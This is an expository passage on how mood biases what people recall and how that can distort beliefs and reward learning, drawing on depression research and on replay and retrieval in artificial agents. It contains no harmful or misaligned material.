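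The preference and the benefits both come from simulations, so they depend on the model being right. Antonov and colleagues also assume that people calculate gain correctly given what they remember, and that need is equal everywhere. The second assumption is reasonable for this task but would not be for most others.

### What carries over to artificial agents

Rouhani and Niv link memory for surprise to the brain's noradrenaline system and memory for promising cues to dopamine. A replay buffer has neither, so the biology doesn't transfer. People remember shocks and jackpots better than routine drives home, but that is no reason to build the same preference into a machine or to delete its records of successful drives.

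The sampling problem is the same, but the best solution depends on how many memories the agent can consult before it acts. A language-model agent with room for five memories in its prompt is closer to a person imagining a few outcomes than to an Atari agent replaying millions of transitions. If one run in two hundred destroyed a customer's data, five records drawn at random would include such a run only about 2.5% of the time, so there is a good case for retrieving one deliberately. But the agent would then see one disaster in five records, far above the true rate. It would need something in place of the weights to correct for this, such as a count of how many runs ended each way.

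The account of forgetting may also apply to neural networks. A network's estimate for an action it no longer takes can drift while it trains on other things, much as the values did in the model. Replaying old mistakes could then help even if the agent had once learned them perfectly, as long as the record of what happened is more reliable than the current estimate. A replay buffer has an advantage over human memory because its stored transitions don't fade.

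## Mood and recall in people

Unlike surprise and extremity, which are features of the remembered event, mood is a state of the person remembering and can change from one recall to the next. Someone who looks back on the same year first in a good mood and then in a bad one may therefore recall a different sample of the same stored memories each time and reach a different conclusion.

### Mood-congruent and mood-dependent recall

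People more easily recall material whose tone matches their current mood (mood-congruent recall) and material of any tone that they learned in the same mood (mood-dependent recall). Suppose someone reads a list containing "funeral" and "chair" while happy, then tries to remember it while sad. Mood congruence makes "funeral" easier to recall because it is a sad word, while mood dependence makes both words harder to recall because the person's mood has changed.

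The two effects are hard to separate in memories of people's own lives, because a sad event usually makes the person sad at the time. Latgé-Tovar, Bertrand and colleagues warn in *Mood-congruent memory in healthy adults* (2022) that this can bias studies of autobiographical memory. Word lists avoid the problem because experimenters can choose the tone of the words and the mood of the reader separately.

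Mood dependence is also the less predictable of the two. *Searching for Mood Dependent Memory* (1995) describes its causes and the conditions under which it occurs as poorly understood. Among other factors, the paper examines whether people whose mood has changed are especially likely to forget events they generated themselves by reasoning or imagining.

### How a mood could bring back a memory

The best-known explanation is the network theory Gordon Bower published in 1981. It treats memory as a web in which each concept is a node linked to related concepts. Losing a job activates the node for sadness, and the activation spreads to bodily reactions, to words such as "miserable" and to memories of other sad events, which then come to mind more easily. *Mood-congruent memory revisited* (Faul and LaBar, 2023) includes a diagram of the theory in which opposite emotions inhibit each other, so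 sadness also makes happy memories harder to recall. If activation flows back along the same links, remembering an earlier dismissal keeps the node for sadness active and prolongs the mood.

A mood can also affect which information gets stored. *The Implications of Arousal Effects for the Study of Affect and Memory* describes two roles for emotion in Bower's theory, as a cue that retrieves old information and as a filter on new information. The filter resembles a rule that decides what an artificial agent stores, while the cue affects only which stored memories are retrieved.

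Cohen and Kahana (2022), in *A memory-based theory of emotional disorders*, offer a more detailed account based on retrieved-context models. These models assume that the mind keeps a slowly changing background state, called the context, and attaches each new event to it. Their central prediction, according to Lohnas and Healey's review of the behavioural and brain evidence, is that recalling an event brings back the context in which it happened.

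Cohen and Kahana include emotion in the context, both how pleasant or unpleasant it is and how intense. A person who has an argument at work stores the argument together with the distress it caused. When a later setback produces a similar state, that state cues the memory of the argument. Recalling the argument brings back some of the original distress, which becomes part of the cue for whatever the person remembers next. One painful memory can therefore lead to another, even if the two events have nothing in common except how they felt.

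This mechanism can produce both mood-congruent and mood-dependent recall. A sad event creates a sad context, so a later sad mood matches it regardless of how the person felt before the event. A neutral event that happens to someone who is already sad also becomes linked to a sad context, so a later sad mood matches that too.

Some evidence supports the idea that emotion works as a cue. *The power of negative and positive episodic memories* reports that people who study negative and neutral items mixed together tend to recall the negative ones in clusters. But if context at retrieval were the main cause of the memory advantage for emotional material, people who cluster more should also have a larger advantage, and researchers have not shown that they do.

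### Experiments with healthy people

To test mood-congruent recall, researchers usually put people into a mood and then give them a memory task. In the Velten procedure, participants read statements about themselves meant to make them happy or sad. Other experiments use hypnosis, music, film clips or imagined scenes. In a 1978 experiment, participants won or lost a game before recalling a list of words. Winners recalled more of the positive words, but losers did not recall more of the negative ones.

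Latgé-Tovar and colleagues reviewed 68 such studies of healthy adults and listed the effect as present in 53, absent in 14 and mixed in one. These results support the effect, but the review covered only published work, most participants were students, and the count doesn't show how large the effect is.

Latgé-Tovar and colleagues conclude that participants' beliefs about what the experimenter wants are not the main cause of mood effects on memory, but may contribute in some designs. In one study, experimenters told some participants that people in an induced mood tend to recall material that conflicts with it, yet these participants still recalled personal events that matched their mood. In *Are Real Moods Required to Reveal Mood-Congruent and Mood-Dependent Memory?*, students who only acted happy or sad showed very different memory effects from people in real moods.

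The effect also appears without mood induction. Mayer and McCormick, in *Mood-congruent recall and natural mood*, found it in three studies of 614 people in their everyday moods. The tasks were indirect, such as naming a kind of weather beginning with C, which could be "clear" or "cloudy". Another study also found mood-congruent memory in daily life. Participants rated their mood every 10 to 20 minutes and were given a memory task when the rating was clearly good or bad.

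Mood can also produce memories of things that didn't happen. Faul and LaBar describe an experiment in which people studied lists of related words and later tried to recall them. Frightened participants tended to "remember" fear-related words that had not been on the lists, and angry ones did the same with anger-related words. False memories differ from a skewed sample because reweighting can't restore the right proportions unless the person can tell which memories are false. But results for single emotions may not generalise. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* predicts that the effects of an emotion such as fear will vary with the situation, the person and the culture.

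### Mood at learning and mood at recall

Only 14 of the 68 studies separated the effect of mood during learning from its effect during recall. Seven of them tested learning, and all seven found an effect. The other seven tested recall, and five found an effect. Latgé-Tovar and colleagues suggest that mood at recall may therefore play only a minimal role.

This conclusion seems too strong. Both failures came from the same 1981 article, in experiments with 16 people each. If the two failures had fallen at random among the 14 studies, the chance of both landing in the recall group would have been 23%. It is reasonable to conclude that mood affects learning, but the comparison is too small to show that mood matters less at recall.

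Mood after learning may also affect recall. *Mood During Consolidation Retroactively Biases Memory for Past Emotional Events* describes an experiment that made people happy or sad after they had seen emotional material, while their brains were still stabilising the new memories. As the title indicates, the later mood biased their memory of the material.

If mood acts mainly during learning, a person who has recovered from a bad month still has an unrepresentative record of it. The record may be representative if mood acts mainly at recall, and the person then only has to wait for the mood to pass to remember the month accurately.

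### Depression

Low mood in depression is more severe and lasts longer than any a laboratory can induce, so depression provides a test of how mood affects recall. Later work cites an early meta-analysis, *Mood-congruent recall of affectively toned stimuli* (Matt, Vázquez and Campbell, 1992), as evidence that mood-congruent recall is well established. *Depression and Episodic Memory Across the Adult Lifespan* (James, Weiss-Cowie and colleagues, 2021), a much larger meta-analysis, combined 995 results from 205 studies that compared depressed people with controls.

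They measured differences with Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations. A negative value means that the depressed group remembered less. The overall difference was −0.36, but it depended heavily on the emotional tone of the material and on what people did with it while learning:

| Material | All tasks | Tasks about oneself | Tasks about something else |
|---|---|---|---|
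| Positive | −0.39 | −0.45 | −0.23 |
| Neutral | −0.42 | – | – |
| Negative | −0.08 | +0.26 | −0.11 |

In a typical task about oneself, participants judge whether an adjective describes them. Depressed people remembered more negative material than controls only in these tasks. If scores follow a bell curve, the value of +0.26 for negative words means that the average depressed person remembered more of them than about 60% of controls did, and the value of −0.45 for positive words means that the average depressed person remembered more of them than only about 33% of controls did. In tasks about something else, such as judging whether a caption fits a picture, the gap between positive and negative material was only 0.12 and could have been due to chance.

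On most kinds of task, then, memory is generally impaired but largely spared for negative material, so what remains easy to remember is disproportionately negative. Memory for negative material is unusually good only when the material concerns the self.

Problems with attention during learning may explain some of this. Foland-Ross and Gotlib (2012), in *Cognitive and Neural Aspects of Information Processing in Major Depressive Disorder*, conclude that depressed people have trouble turning away from negative material once it has their attention, though they don't notice it any faster than others do. This difficulty would give negative material more time to enter memory.

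The bias may not depend on people's mood when they are tested. James and colleagues found no sign that the effect of emotional tone differed between people who were currently depressed and those who had recovered. They estimated the difference at 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.36 to 0.41, so there could still be a fairly large difference in either direction. If the bias persists after recovery, current mood can't be its only cause.

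Studies of implicit memory, where past experience affects performance without deliberate recall, have found similar results in people who are currently depressed. *A meta-analytic review of mood-congruent implicit memory in depressed mood* (2014) combined 20 studies and found preferential memory for negative information, although the individual results had often conflicted. In *The abnormal implicit memory to positive and negative stimuli*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that depressed patients performed 0.60 standard deviations worse than controls on positive material and about as well as controls on negative material.

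People who had recovered still showed a deficit of 0.80 for positive material. But only three of the 26 studies covered recovery, and the paper reports a deficit in these people's memory for negative material in the abstract but an advantage in the results. It therefore can't establish whether the bias persists after recovery.

### When the effect is weak or absent

Mood seems to affect recall less when people have another cue to the memory. Fiedler and Stroehm showed people photographs of pleasant and unpleasant scenes, some of which belonged to themed groups while others stood alone. Mood affected recall of the isolated photographs but not the grouped ones. A theme gives people another cue, so they need mood less.

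The same reasoning may apply to recognition tests, which show people an item and ask whether they have seen it before, because the item itself is a strong cue. In *Recognition memory for pictorial material in subclinical depression*, Ramponi, Murphy and colleagues (2010) showed neutral pictures to 14 people with mild depressive symptoms and 14 without. Each picture had either a neutral caption or a negative one, such as "where Johnny had a bad fall" for a staircase. Two weeks later, the type of caption made no difference to recognition in either group. In a second experiment, both groups remembered negative pictures in more detail than neutral ones.

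Mirandola and Toffalini (2016), in *Arousal—But Not Valence—Reduces False Memories at Retrieval*, induced a mood just before a recognition test on photographs of everyday events. People in good and bad moods did equally well, and both groups recognised more than people in a neutral mood. Recognition depended on how emotionally aroused they were, not on whether the emotion was pleasant. Whether a mood is pleasant can sometimes affect recognition, however. In an experiment that Faul and LaBar describe, people who were sad during learning were better at recognising sad faces later, although happy people showed no advantage for happy faces.

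The material also has to be clearly emotional. In one experiment in the review by Latgé-Tovar and colleagues, people remembered strongly emotional words better when the words matched their mood, but slightly emotional words better when they didn't. In a follow-up, participants took longer to judge the tone of a slightly emotional word when it conflicted with their mood, and the extra thought may have helped them remember it.

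Self-reference also matters in healthy people, at least for bad moods. When participants in a negative mood judged adjectives, they had better memory for negative words they had accepted as describing themselves, but not for those they had accepted as describing their mothers. Participants in a positive mood had better memory for positive words in both cases.

### When a mood sustains itself

Both accounts of mood-congruent recall allow a loop in which a bad mood makes bad memories easier to recall and those memories maintain the mood. Whether this happens depends on how strongly mood affects recall and on which memories the person has. *Technology and Reflection* reports that people remember about twice as many positive events as negative ones, and that the feelings attached to negative memories fade faster.

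A simple calculation shows why the strength matters. Let m be a person's mood, from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good), and suppose that

$$\text{odds of recalling a good memory} = 2 \times c^{\,m}$$

The 2 reflects the usual surplus of good memories, so in a neutral mood two out of three recalled memories are good. The constant c measures how strongly mood affects recall. We count a good memory as 1 and a bad one as −1, and assume that mood drifts toward the average of what the person recalls.

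When a person's mood has fallen to −0.8 and c is 7, about 30% of the memories that come to mind are good, and the average is −0.41. That is better than the current mood, so the mood improves, more good memories return and the person recovers. If c is 50, only 8% are good and the average is −0.84, so the mood sinks and settles near −0.88, even though the person still has twice as many good memories as bad ones.

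The figures are invented, and laboratory studies don't measure c. But Cohen and Kahana's model similarly predicts that low mood can persist after a long period of stress. It also predicts intrusive memories of painful events and improvement from cognitive-behavioural therapy.

Cohen (2023), in *A Memory-Based Theory of Emotional Disorders*, tested part of this outside the laboratory. In two samples, people with and without depression or anxiety reported their emotional responses to events over one week. Recent bad events made a new bad event feel worse and a new good one feel less good. Recent good events had the opposite effects. People whose negative emotional context updated faster had more severe symptoms, and repetitive negative thinking accounted for this link.

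These results show that emotion carries over from one event to the next. They are weaker evidence for the full loop, because participants reported how they felt about new events, not which old events came to mind.

### Recalling good memories to repair a bad mood

People in a bad mood can also deliberately think of something pleasant, which psychologists call mood repair. This works against the loop, and it may explain why good moods often affect memory more consistently than bad ones, since few people want to change a good mood.

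Faul and LaBar describe an experiment by Rusting and DeHart that shows how much the effect of mood on recall varies between people. Participants first wrote sentences using positive and negative words, then recalled unhappy events until they felt bad. One group had to think about those events more positively, another had to keep dwelling on them, and a control group listed whatever came to mind. Everyone then tried to recall the words from the first task.

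Dwelling on the events led people to recall more negative words. In the group that had to think more positively, people who were confident they could control a bad mood recalled more positive words, while those with low confidence recalled more negative ones. The control group showed no bias either way, so successfully making people sad doesn't guarantee mood-congruent recall.

Other traits have similar effects. After a sad mood induction, people with high self-esteem retrieved more positive memories than people with low self-esteem. Healthy participants with higher depression scores recalled more negative experiences. People with few depressive symptoms therefore seem better able to break the loop than those most at risk. However, the evidence is correlational, so difficulty with mood repair could be a cause or a result of depressive symptoms.

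Repairing a mood is also harder when people are absorbed in the emotion. In two studies, *The role of emotional engagement and mood valence in retrieval fluency* found that people who became deeply engaged in their emotions had more trouble retrieving personal memories that conflicted with their mood than people who kept some distance from them.

Laboratory instructions may also interfere with mood repair. In experiments that used music to change people's moods, participants recalled personal memories that matched their mood when the researchers had asked them to let the music affect them, but not in two experiments without that request. Another study varied the instructions and found no difference in recall of a word list, so it remains unclear whether instructions have this effect.

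### Does biased recall distort beliefs?

A person can recall an unrepresentative sample and still know that it is unrepresentative. To show that mood-congruent recall distorts beliefs, researchers therefore need to measure what people conclude as well as what they remember.

Mayer, Gaschke and colleagues (1992), in *Mood-congruent judgment is a general effect*, found that people consider events more likely when those events match their mood. For example, a person thinks good weather is more likely when happy than when unhappy. They studied natural moods in three samples of 202, 1,065 and 524 people, the last from a whole US state. The judgements did not have to concern the participants themselves.

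This is good evidence that mood and expectations go together, but it doesn't show that memory connects them. A person could forecast sunshine because they recalled several sunny days, or because they felt good when they thought about tomorrow. Joseph Forgas's affect infusion model, which Faul and LaBar outline, allows for both. It predicts the strongest mood effects when people rely on a quick feeling or have to construct a judgement from what they know, and weak effects when they already have a settled answer or are pursuing a specific goal, such as mood repair.

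Mood may affect judgement by biasing recall, or people may consult their feelings directly. Researchers could separate these two routes by giving some people a complete record of the relevant events. The record should remove most of the effect if mood acts only through biased recall, but much of the effect should remain if people consult their feelings directly.

Whether recall counts as biased also depends on the comparison. The meta-analyses of depression compare depressed people with healthy controls, who tend to remember the past more favourably than they experienced it. A depressed person who recalls good and bad events equally often has a negative bias compared with the controls, but could be closer to the truth if the events really were evenly balanced. Researchers who use laboratory word lists know how many items of each kind people saw, but cannot tell from the results whether a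 person's view of their own life is accurate.

### Mood and the value of rewards

Even without any selection among memories, mood can also distort what people learn by changing how rewarding an outcome feels. Eldar and Niv tested a model of this in 2015. *Parameters as Trait Indicators*, which summarises work by Eldar and colleagues, describes how mood and the perception of outcomes influence each other. Repeatedly getting more than expected improves mood, and a good mood makes the next reward feel larger. Unexpected losses worsen mood, and a bad mood makes losses feel worse.

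In a simplified version of the model,

$$\text{felt reward} = r + f\,m$$

where r is the actual reward, m is mood from −1 to 1, and f sets how much mood affects the feeling. Suppose a café visit is always worth 10 and f is 2. Someone who discovers the café during a very happy month experiences each visit as worth 12 and learns to expect 12. When the mood fades to neutral, the same visit feels like 10, which is a disappointment of 2. If several such disappointments lower the person's mood to −1, the visit feels like 8 and falls short by 4. The café hasn't changed, but the estimate rises and falls with the mood, and each swing helps to cause the next.

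Unlike replay bias, this error lies in the remembered rewards themselves. It can occur even if the person remembers every visit and recalls good and bad ones in the right proportions. Importance-sampling weights couldn't correct the estimate, since they change only how much each record counts.

*Mood as Representation of Momentum* (2016) argues that moods help people learn more efficiently about a natural environment. A run of good surprises can be a sign that conditions are improving in general. If several fruit trees yield more than expected in early summer, a forager who becomes more optimistic about all trees will adjust faster than one who learns about each tree separately. This benefit depends on the rewards changing together, so it would be a mistake to become optimistic about fruit because of unrelated good luck.

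Sadness doesn't always interfere with learning from rewards. *What is in the feedback?* compared people in happy, sad and neutral moods on a task where the feedback was usually, but not always, correct. The sad group felt sad but performed no worse than the others in either phase of the task. The paper suggests that arousal may matter more than whether the mood is pleasant, and the sadness induced in the study was low in arousal.

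### Changing cues and fixed priorities

Mood acts as a cue for recall, so the same memory can be easy to recall one day and hard the next. Suppose 60% of someone's days at work are good and worth 10, and the rest are bad and worth 0, so the true average is 6. If a good mood doubles the odds of recalling a good day and a bad mood halves them, the job seems worth 7.5 in a good mood and 4.3 in a bad one. In contrast, a transition's replay priority is the same regardless of the agent's situation when it samples.

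If a person spends equal time in each mood, these estimates average 5.9, which is nearly right. A fixed preference for good outcomes would make every estimate too high. The changing bias does more harm when mood also affects when people make decisions. For example, someone who thinks about resigning only on bad days will always use the estimate of 4.3.

Retrieval in language-model agents is the closer parallel, because it matches memories to the present task. Emotion-matched retrieval for chatbots is the most literal version, but the results of ordinary similarity search also change with the situation. Agents often need this. For example, a robot with a low battery should consult its earlier trips with a low battery, because its chance of getting home depends on the charge and an average over all trips would give the wrong estimate.

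Matching memories to a mood can be justified in the same way. Fear in a dark street may usefully bring back memories of earlier dangers if the fear is a response to something in the street. The problem arises when the mood is unrelated to the question. A person who is sad about a bereavement and wonders whether to change jobs recalls memories that match the sadness and reveal little about the job. A language-model agent could make a similar mistake if it searched its memory for the tone of a user's message instead of the facts of the request.

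Replaying a surprising transition usually shrinks its TD error, which lowers its priority, so the preference for replaying it tends to fade unless the surprise comes from chance. Recalling a sad memory can instead deepen the mood that brought it to mind, making similar memories easier to recall. A language-model agent could get into the same kind of loop within a single task if it uses what it has just retrieved to write its next search.

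Standard replay has no equivalent of mood repair, though a language-model agent could run a second search for memories that conflict with the first set. People repair a mood to feel better, so they may replace an overly bleak sample of memories with an overly cheerful one. An agent doesn't need to feel better, so its designer can have the second search look for contrary outcomes, good or bad, and report how common each one was.
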